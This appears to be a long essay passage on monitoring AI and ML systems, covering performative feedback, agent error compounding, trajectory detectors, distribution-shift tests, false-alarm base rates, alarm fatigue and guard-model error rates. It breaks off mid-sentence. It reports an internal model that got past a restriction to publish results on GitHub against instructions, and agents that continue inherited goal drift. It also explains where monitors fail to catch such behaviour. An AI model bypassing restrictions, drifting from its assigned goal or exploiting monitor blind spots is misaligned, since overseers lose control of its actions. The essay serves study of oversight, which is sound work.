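Even a system that controls nothing directly can change its own inputs, because people act on its predictions. The study of this effect is called performative prediction, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits Perdomo and colleagues with starting it.

Suppose a bank sets interest rates by forecasting how many borrowers will default, and higher rates cause more defaults. With invented numbers, say the default rate is 5% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 5% then produces 7.5% defaults. The bank retrains on the new data and forecasts 7.5%, which produces 8.75%. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10%, where forecast and result agree. Researchers call such a point performatively stable, because the forecast is right about the population that results from acting on it. Retraining reaches this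 point only if borrowers react mildly enough to the rates. If the default rate instead rose by 1.2 points for each point of the forecast, the bank would forecast 5%, then 11%, then 18.2%, and its forecasts would keep falling short of actual defaults.

A forecast that proves accurate in this way can still be a bad one. If depositors react to forecasts of a bank run so that runs happen exactly as often as predicted, any forecast is perfectly calibrated. But a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible here, while a forecast of 0% has none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration test of a broad kind and still have the greatest possible error.

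Novelty detectors handle these cases badly. If the bank refits its detector whenever it retrains, the new borrowers become the reference set, and the detector accepts them even though the default rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Sometimes the inputs don't change at all. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. Those patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital gave them less care because of the rating, their admission records would look the same, but their outcomes would change.

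### When a system gains by changing its inputs

In these examples, the change in the inputs is a side effect. Krueger and colleagues studied whether a learning system might come to cause such changes because they improve its score. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

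They built two small tests of this. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but takes 1 from the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to maximise only the current reward, so an agent that works as intended should defect. An agent that cooperates has learned to improve its own future situation, which is harmless in this game but would be a problem in the recommender.

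Agents with ordinary training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. This is partly because the selection step compares learners after their earlier moves have taken effect, so it favours those whose earlier moves improved their later rewards. Q-learning, a different algorithm, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs with no selection step. This sometimes happened because an agent's previous move is usually the same as its current one, so cooperating tends to coincide with the better row of the payoff table.

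The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its investment. In most settings this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but in the worst case it remained as high as 20%.

The third experiment was a simulated news service. At each step, the simulation picked a user, the recommender chose which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked it. Across 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.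 Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows that a change in the training method can produce the behaviour while the score stays the same. It doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a real service, because they built the feedback into the simulation. A detector might also miss the change in the audience. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to one type of user that had been there from the start, so a detector that checked users one at a time would classify each of them as familiar.

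### Language models and their own history

A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a program, and adds the action and its result to the record. Each new input therefore includes the agent's own earlier output.

The simplest model of failure assumes that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects an error. It then finishes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ, and its chance of doing so falls to one half at

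H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

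Length alone might make a conversation harder, so the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a pattern of mistakes. As with the imitation learner on the road, earlier errors lead to more errors.

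Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the history helped the other models. Since many agents now reason before they act, the effect is probably weaker in current systems than in the models that first showed it. However, an agent that has edited a set of files still has to work with the edited files, even if it ignores the conversation. Sinha and colleagues also found that a model's own errors cause further ones in more realistic agent tasks, including web shopping.

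*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate as a useful baseline that the evidence has not confirmed. In the studies it reviews, failures cluster at particular stages, and runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. The triggers of these derailments remain hard to predict. If runs do split in this way, an operator can infer little about any single run from an average error rate per step.

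Agents can also drift away from their goal. *Technical Report* (2025) found drift in every agent tested over more than 100,000 tokens, most strongly when the task required the agent to adapt over a long period and its surroundings pushed it towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reported that recent agents held firmly to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, even under pressure. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. Testing an agent only from a clean start would miss this, and in practice agents often take over work that another agent began.

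Developers have begun to address the problem in training. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that common reinforcement-learning methods correct for mismatches in single tokens or whole sequences, but not for how earlier tokens change the states that follow. Adding that correction improved both reasoning and training stability. *ReflectPO* (2026) rewards agents for recovering from their own errors in long tasks, and the trained agents could do so to some extent. Like DAgger, it helps only with errors that an agent can still undo.

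### Familiar steps on an unfamiliar path

Suppose a shop's AI assistant normally looks up a customer, issues a refund and moves on to the next customer. One night it does this 400 times for people who never asked for a refund. A detector that scores individual steps, or the transitions between them, flags nothing, because look-ups and refunds are both ordinary and often follow each other. The sequence is unusual only in its length and the lack of any request at the start.

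Comparing whole paths has the opposite problem, because almost any long run differs from every run in the reference set. If an agent has 20 kinds of step to choose from, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten steps. A useful detector has to pick out the differences that matter. Checking a long run repeatedly also creates many chances for a false alarm.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and giving the result to standard anomaly detectors. The test plans came from collections of agent tasks, and a language model had inserted one to three wrong steps into some of them, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about phone contracts. The best standard detector reached an F1 score of 0.69, while flagging every plan would score about 0.63. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged plans that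 really are anomalous, and has a maximum of 1.) Averaging hides an odd step in a plan just as it hides a few odd tokens in a text.

Advani's own detector reads the steps in order. It trains only on normal plans, learning to rebuild each sequence from a compressed summary and to match each plan with its task. It scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on the two collections. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Advani set the threshold using anomalies made by the same language model, in the same way, as those in the test. The detector also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections of agent logs, but neither contained normal runs, so its false alarm rate on such logs is unknown. F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of up to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten, and even these longer plans are very short for an agent that works for hours.

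Detectors can also learn from examples of bad paths. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 63,484 agent runs, half of them normal. They made the other half by altering one step of a good run and having a language model continue plausibly from there. Some of the altered runs contain a reasoning or execution error. Others loop or take a detour, with steps that are "locally plausible but globally inefficient". In the rest, the agent keeps going after it has finished the task, or when the task is impossible. General-purpose language models struggled to recognise the bad runs and had even more trouble finding the step where each one went wrong. Finding that step matters because the agent can return to the point before it and try again. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the collection, but it was tested on the same kinds of failure it had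 learned from, so its success may not extend to new kinds.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work unaided for long periods, that took unwanted actions its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it got past a restriction and published them on GitHub. OpenAI notes that many safety controls judge actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones, so a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, gave users a fuller view of each session, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session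 and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and its staff already knew about the failures they replayed, so the test is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

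## Can a monitor notice a shift that no single input shows?

Every detector so far scores one picture, conversation or agent run at a time, and some shifts can't be detected that way. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a bad winter raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 5% to 15%. Each X-ray still looks like the ones in the reference set, and only the proportion of pneumonia cases has changed. Statisticians call this label shift.

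A test score is an average over the inputs in the test, so it depends on their mix. Suppose an X-ray classifier misses 30% of pneumonia cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 2% of other patients. If pneumonia cases rise from 5% of X-rays before the winter to 15% during it, the classifier's error rate rises from 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4% to 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.2%. The overall score from before the winter now understates the error rate, even though the developer tested both kinds of X-ray thoroughly.

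A monitor can catch this change by counting how many X-rays the classifier labels as pneumonia. This example assumes for simplicity that the classifier labels every X-ray correctly, and that the monitor raises an alarm when 10 or more of the latest 100 are labeled pneumonia. That happens in 2.8% of batches at the old share of 5%, and in 94% at a share of 15%. With batches of 20 and an alarm at 4 or more cases, the monitor catches the change 35% of the time.

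### Comparing a window with the reference set

Counting works here because the hospital knows which category to watch. When it doesn't, it can use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of inputs plausibly came from the same distribution:

1. Reduce each input in the reference set and in a recent window to a few numbers, such as the classifier's output probabilities.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how much the two sets of numbers differ.
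3. Work out how often a difference that large would arise by chance if nothing had changed, and raise an alarm if the answer is below a limit such as 5%.

A common choice for the second step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which plots the share of inputs below each value for both sets and takes the largest gap between the two curves. In the X-ray example, the gap in the pneumonia probability is about 0.10. With 10,000 reference X-rays and a limit of 5%, that gap counts as significant once the window holds about 190 X-rays. If the classifier has ten categories, the monitor runs ten tests, and the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among them, so the window needs about 310 X-rays.

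Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) compared many versions of this procedure on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They reduced the pictures in several ways, including standard statistical compression, autoencoders (networks that compress a picture into 32 numbers) and the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier. They also trained a "domain classifier" to tell old pictures from new ones, and treated accuracy better than chance as evidence of a shift. They altered between 10% and 100% of the new pictures and varied the window from 10 to 10,000 pictures.

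Running one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per category on the classifier's probabilities worked best overall. The table gives the share of trials in which this method detected each shift, at a 5% limit.

| Shift | 10 pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
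| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Some or all pictures of one category removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Only one category left, some pictures altered | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shift in the fifth row is the closest to the X-ray example and among the hardest to detect. The domain classifier did poorly with 100 pictures or fewer because it has to learn the difference from half of them before testing on the rest.

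Output probabilities did well at detecting shifts, even though they miss many novel pictures one at a time. A point detector needs the model to be less certain about novel inputs than familiar ones, whereas a two-sample test needs only a difference between them. Ren and colleagues' translator had lower perplexity on computing texts than on familiar ones, so perplexity failed as a point detector, with an AUROC of 0.343. A two-sample test on a batch of those texts could have used the same difference as evidence of a shift.

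Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any reduction can hide a shift, because many different inputs reduce to the same numbers. They consider a hidden shift unlikely unless someone is trying to deceive the monitor.

### Why not compare the raw inputs?

Tests lose power as the number of features grows, even if the real difference between the two sets of inputs stays the same. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) studied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a popular statistic that compares how similar inputs are within each set with how similar they are across the sets.

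Suppose the old and new inputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and the new ones are shifted by 1 in a single feature. With three features, the average squared distance is 6 between two old inputs and 7 between an old and a new one. With 1,000 features, the averages are 2,000 and 2,001, but individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 89, so variation in the unchanged features makes the shift hard to see.

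In this example, with d features and the test's usual settings,

MMD² ≈ 1 / ((d + 2)e),

where e is about 2.718. The value falls from about 0.0036 with 100 features to 0.00037 with 1,000. The error in estimating it doesn't depend on d, so it becomes ever harder to tell from zero. Earlier experiments had suggested that the test copes well with many features, but Reddi and colleagues point out that some of them shifted every feature at once, which makes the problem easier as features are added.

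### Checking continuously

A two-sample test limits the chance of a false alarm in a single check, but a monitor checks repeatedly. If the hospital tests a fresh batch every day with a 5% false-alarm limit and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Dividing the 5% among the days keeps the overall chance within 5%, but the limits for later checks become very small. Under one standard division, the limit for the hundredth check is 0.0003%.

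Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence, which can be understood as betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.05 = 3 for each pneumonia case and by 0.85/0.95 = 0.895 for each other X-ray. If the share is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every X-ray and raise an alarm at 20. If the share is 15%, the stake reaches 20 after about 50 X-rays.

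This bet is designed for a new share of 15%, but the new share is rarely known in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses methods that need no such guess. They produce a confidence sequence, a running lower limit that, with a chosen probability, never exceeds the true average. The paper compares this with an ordinary confidence limit on simulated data. When checked once, both were wrong no more often than the intended 10%. When checked continuously, the ordinary limit's error rate soon exceeded 10%, while the confidence sequence's did not.

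A change that comes late is harder to detect, because the stake tends to shrink while the share stays at 5%. After 1,000 ordinary X-rays, it would take more than 700 winter ones to restore the stake. The standard solution is to start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any test succeeds. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits only how often false alarms come, not the chance of ever raising one. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ inputs. For an average wait of at least 10,000 X-rays, the hospital would set the alarm at a stake of 10,000, and it would then detect the winter change after about 130 X-rays.

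### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough data, a test for any change at all will nearly always find one. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as coming from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier. In another dataset, they detected a shift in photographs of objects taken from new angles, but it did not reduce accuracy.

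Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate has risen. They compute an upper limit on the model's error rate before deployment, U, and a running lower limit on its error rate since then, L, and raise an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. Whatever form the shift takes, the chance of ever raising an alarm while the increase stays within ε is below a level chosen beforehand. The proof assumes independent inputs, which an agent that shapes its own inputs doesn't provide.

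In a test on a digit classifier with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the monitor did not consistently raise an alarm when the digits were blurred or had zigzags drawn over them. It did when the digits were moved slightly, although people would probably find that change the least troublesome. A test for any shift would count all three changes as reasons for an alarm.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that such a test takes longer on average to raise an alarm when the increase in error is smaller. Podkopaev and Ramdas's running error rate adds delay because it averages over the whole period since deployment. If a model makes 5% errors on its first 10,000 inputs and 25% afterwards, the average takes another 3,333 inputs to pass 10%. Restarting the test would shorten this delay.

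### When nobody knows the right answers

The test for harm needs correct labels, which are often expensive or late. Rabanser and colleagues suggested having people label only the pictures that the domain classifier is most confident are new. If the model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labeling between 0.1% and 1% of the pictures.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to work without any labels. It trains the classifier's last layer to represent many plausible versions of the classifier. On batches of familiar inputs, it samples some of these versions and records the largest share of inputs on which any of them disagrees with the main classifier. It raises an alarm when a new batch produces more disagreement than, say, 95% of the familiar ones.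 The idea is that the versions will still agree after a harmless shift but disagree after a harmful one, because the training data didn't determine the answer for the new inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on images and hospital records, and report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with earlier methods on harmful ones. But their guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. All the versions share the same features, so they may all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, just as Li and colleagues' classifier confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Without labels, no method can detect a shift that changes only the right answers, as when less aggressive care raises the death rate of asthma patients with pneumonia.

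A small number of labels removes much of this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a language model judges 10,000 chatbot replies and finds 8% of them bad. People check another 200 replies and find 12% bad, while the judge finds 9% of the same 200 bad. The judge is about 3 percentage points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%.

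This estimate is more precise than one based on the people's labels alone, because the correction varies only where the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 5% of the replies, the standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. The monitor uses the estimate in the same kind of sequential test. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise and so delays the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds. In tests on images, radio signals and a language model, the combined method detected harm sooner and more accurately than methods that used only true labels or no true labels.

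Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 language models and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts shifted to another period, user group or region. The models followed instructions less well after the shift, particularly when the users came from a different group or region. Over time, this decline correlated with the measured shift in prompts, which gives some support to monitoring prompts as an early warning. But a monitor that compares only prompts would miss other changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes in the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves and its rules for refusing requests.

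### Batches against single inputs

A batch can also help to identify which inputs are odd. In its *mad research update*, EleutherAI tested this on its quirky models, which answer by a faulty rule for "Bob". On Mistral 7B, the best detector that scored each question separately had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best one that could use the whole unlabelled test set reached 0.94.

The second detector, quantum entropy, first rescales the model's features so that trusted examples vary equally in all directions. It then gives extra weight to the directions in which the test batch varies most. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and half of the questions are odd and shifted by 3 standard deviations in one direction. The plain Mahalanobis distance adds up all 1,000 directions and separates odd from normal questions with an AUROC of only 0.56. In a batch of 10,000 questions, however, the variance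 along the shifted direction is 3.25 instead of 1, so the detector can find it. Distance along that direction alone gives an AUROC of about 0.97. Li and colleagues found that detecting novel images requires identifying which directions matter, and here the detector can identify them from the batch.

The advantage of a batch depends on odd inputs being common and alike. If only 1% of the questions were odd, the variance along the shifted direction would be 1.09, too small a change to distinguish from noise. EleutherAI points out that Bob has one faulty rule, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly, and that a batch may not help if each anomaly is of a new kind.

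### The price of waiting

A batch alarm comes after the system has acted on the inputs. By the time the hospital's monitor has checked 130 winter X-rays, the classifier has missed about six cases of pneumonia, compared with two in 130 ordinary X-rays. A doctor can reread those X-rays, and the alarm prevents many later misses. The delay is also tolerable for a chatbot whose users gradually change, or for a shop assistant that starts issuing unrequested refunds, if the shop can recover the first few dozen refunds.

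A monitor that waits to collect a batch of actions can't prevent a single disastrous one. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, there is no earlier batch of deletions to learn from, and one strange action among 1,000 moves the curves in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by at most 0.001. To stop the deletion, a monitor has to judge the action before the agent carries it out.

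## What happens to false alarms at deployment scale?

When a monitor checks every input or action in advance, almost all of what it checks is harmless. The usual benchmark threshold flags 5% of familiar inputs, which means about 50 million false alarms a day for a service that handles a billion inputs a day.

Even with a stricter threshold, few alarms are real. Suppose one input in 100,000 is both novel and dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 1% of everything else. If the service handles a billion inputs a day, 10,000 of them are novel and dangerous, and the detector catches 9,500. It also flags about 10 million others, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm took a person one minute to check, checking them all would take about 21,000 people working eight hours a day.

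Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any volume. With base rate π, recall R and false alarm rate F,

P(dangerous | alarm) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Dangerous inputs that the detector flags make up 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.0000095 of all inputs. Harmless inputs that it flags make up 0.99999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two shows that about 0.00095 of flagged inputs are dangerous.

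A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. People who hear only those two figures are likely to expect most alarms to be real, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving about ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Recall matters much less. If it fell from 100% to 70% at the stricter rate, 58% of alarms would still be real.

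Axelsson also noted that when dangerous inputs are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detector's recall. In the billion-input service, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of inputs correctly.

The next table keeps the service's recall at 95% and varies the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
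|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | about 1 in 2 |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer dangerous inputs. In the earlier example with the bell curves N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the best possible detector catches 64% of novel inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, 37% at 1% and only 1.2% at 0.001%. At the 0.001% rate, the billion-input service would catch about 120 of its 10,000 dangerous inputs a day, and one alarm in 86 would be real.

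### Many checks in one task

False alarms also add up within a single task, as they did over the X-ray monitor's daily tests. If a detector checks each of an agent's n steps and its false alarms are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless task is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of being stopped, and one of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance. At 1% per step, the detector stops 87% of the 200-step tasks. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.005% per step.

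If false alarms cluster, the detector stops fewer harmless tasks. An agent working with an unusual file format might set off the detector at every step, while most other agents never do. The share of harmless tasks stopped could then be as low as 0.1%. An operator can measure this share only by running the detector on whole tasks, because testing separate steps doesn't show the clustering. A sequential test, like the one that accumulated evidence from X-rays, can cap the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, but it usually responds more slowly.

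### What frequent alarms do to people

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even a patient brushing their teeth could set off the most urgent kind of alarm.

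Alarm fatigue is the loss of sensitivity to alarms that follows many false ones. Drew and colleagues cite a case, made public in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

An alarm can be correct and still need no response. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013 (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. On the general ward, 38.9% of alarms for clinical conditions were valid but 1.0% were actionable. In intensive care,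 the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%.

Novelty detectors have the same problem. If a detector flags a novel legal text that a translator then translates well, the alarm is correct, but nobody needs to act on it. Such inputs make the ratio worse than the opening calculation suggests. If one input in 100 is novel but harmless and the detector flags 95% of those, it raises another 9.5 million needless alarms a day, nearly doubling the total.

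Bonafide and colleagues also measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms when they were outside the patient's room. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient's monitor had given fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes if it had given 80 or more. On the ward, the response time rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so perhaps the patients with the most alarms had the busiest nurses.

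A larger study by the same group gives some support to that doubt. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that it covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. After the researchers accounted for several factors at once, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, but staffing and the type of alarm did. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, against 10.6 for those with more than two. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and other alarms in 10.4.

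The nurses were also good at guessing which alarms mattered. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, they answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. That average comes from at most 50 alarms, but it suggests that people can work with a low share of real alarms if they have other information. The nurses knew the patient, the type of alarm and what had happened earlier in the shift.

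Someone who reviews alerts about an AI system, or approves an agent's actions, may know much less. A message that an input is "unusual" doesn't tell the reviewer what could go wrong, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, Axelsson thought a security officer would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. The hospital evidence suggests this limit is too strict when alarms carry useful detail, though it is probably about right when they don't.

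### What has reduced alarm fatigue

Attempts to reduce the problem have had modest results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on handling them and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored or delayed answering more than half.

Reviewers disagree about how much technology helps with alarm fatigue. Chromik (2022) found strong evidence that software can relieve it, though most of the publications in that review were about developing the software. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 publications on measures such as filtering alarms and setting limits for each patient. The results varied, and the evidence did not show that the improvements last or make patients safer.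 I would give more weight to the second review on whether the measures work in daily use, because it separates direct tests of an intervention from descriptions of one.

Many of the false alarms have causes that engineers could remove. Drew and colleagues found that monitors often misread a heartbeat because the signal from one electrode was weak, although another electrode showed it clearly. Patients with a lasting irregular rhythm set off the same alarm repeatedly, so the researchers suggest sounding it only when the rhythm starts or stops. Engineers can similarly add a recurring harmless kind of input to a novelty detector's reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with twenty Swahili conversations. Each addition also widens the range of inputs the detector accepts.

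### Published rates for guard models

Guard models detect harm instead of novelty, but the same arithmetic applies to them, and their developers publish more figures. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, AI models' written reasoning and their final replies. Two families, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 2, flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. Six other models, including WildGuard and a later Llama Guard, did the opposite.

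PolyGuard was the most balanced on prompts, with a false alarm rate of 9.1% and a miss rate of 9.6%. YuFeng-XGuard was the most balanced on the rest, but it wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe reasoning and 14.8% of safe replies. Some false alarms are easy to understand. OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard, for example, treated a harmless question about investment products as a request for unqualified financial advice.

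Precision, the share of alarms that are real, looks high in such tests because so many of the examples are unsafe. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a precision of 99.0%, a recall of 96.7% and a false alarm rate of 9.05% for its guard model, LR-GUARD. Together, these figures imply that about nine in ten of the test examples were unsafe. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to traffic in which one item in 1,000 is unsafe, a share I chose for illustration.

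| Guard model and test | Unsafe share of test | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision in test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-GUARD, over-refusal test | about 90% | 9.1% | 96.7% | 99% | 1.1% |
| PolyGuard 8B, *TRACE* prompts | 57% | 9.1% | 90.4% | 92% | 1.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, *TRACE* replies | 45% | 14.8% | 89.4% | 83% | 0.6% |

The three models look quite different in the tests and almost equally poor in the last column.

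### Benchmark rates and traffic rates

Precision changes with the share of unsafe inputs, but the false alarm rate can also differ between a benchmark and live traffic. Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. These requests make up a smaller share of live traffic than of the benchmarks, so the benchmarks tend to overstate the false alarm rate in deployment.

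*PGuard* (2026) reports false-alarm rates on both benchmarks and real-world traffic for one family of guard models. On two over-refusal benchmarks, one version wrongly flagged an average of 6.1% of harmless queries, and the others flagged 13.6% to 15.4%. On real-world traffic that the developers classed as benign, the models intercepted an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of text queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. They intercepted an average of 0.1% to 0.6% of queries that combined text with other media such as pictures. These are the developers' own measurements, and any harmful request left in the benign sample would count as a false alarm. A rate of 3.7% would still mean 37 million interceptions per billion benign text queries.

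Traffic can also be harder than a benchmark, because it contains kinds of input that no test included. For example, one of Feng and colleagues' monitors flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations. If one conversation in 200 were in Swahili, that monitor's overall false alarm rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.5%, but a third of all false alarms would fall on Swahili speakers, who could hardly use the service. Operators therefore need separate rates for different groups of users.

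Small tests can't establish the very low false alarm rates that a large service needs. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops users of a web application from reaching data they have no right to. The guard blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests in simulated traffic, so the paper calculates with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 0.22%. At that upper limit, it would still wrongly block 2.2 million of a billion harmless requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a developer would need roughly 300,000 harmless requests that resemble real traffic, without a single false alarm. Simulated traffic can miss parts of an application, and *BACGUARD*'s tests with an automated web browser reached some that its synthetic data had left out.

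### Capping the false alarm rate

A developer can cap the false alarm rate without knowing how the scores are distributed, by using conformal p-values. The method compares an input's novelty score with the scores of n familiar examples held out from training:

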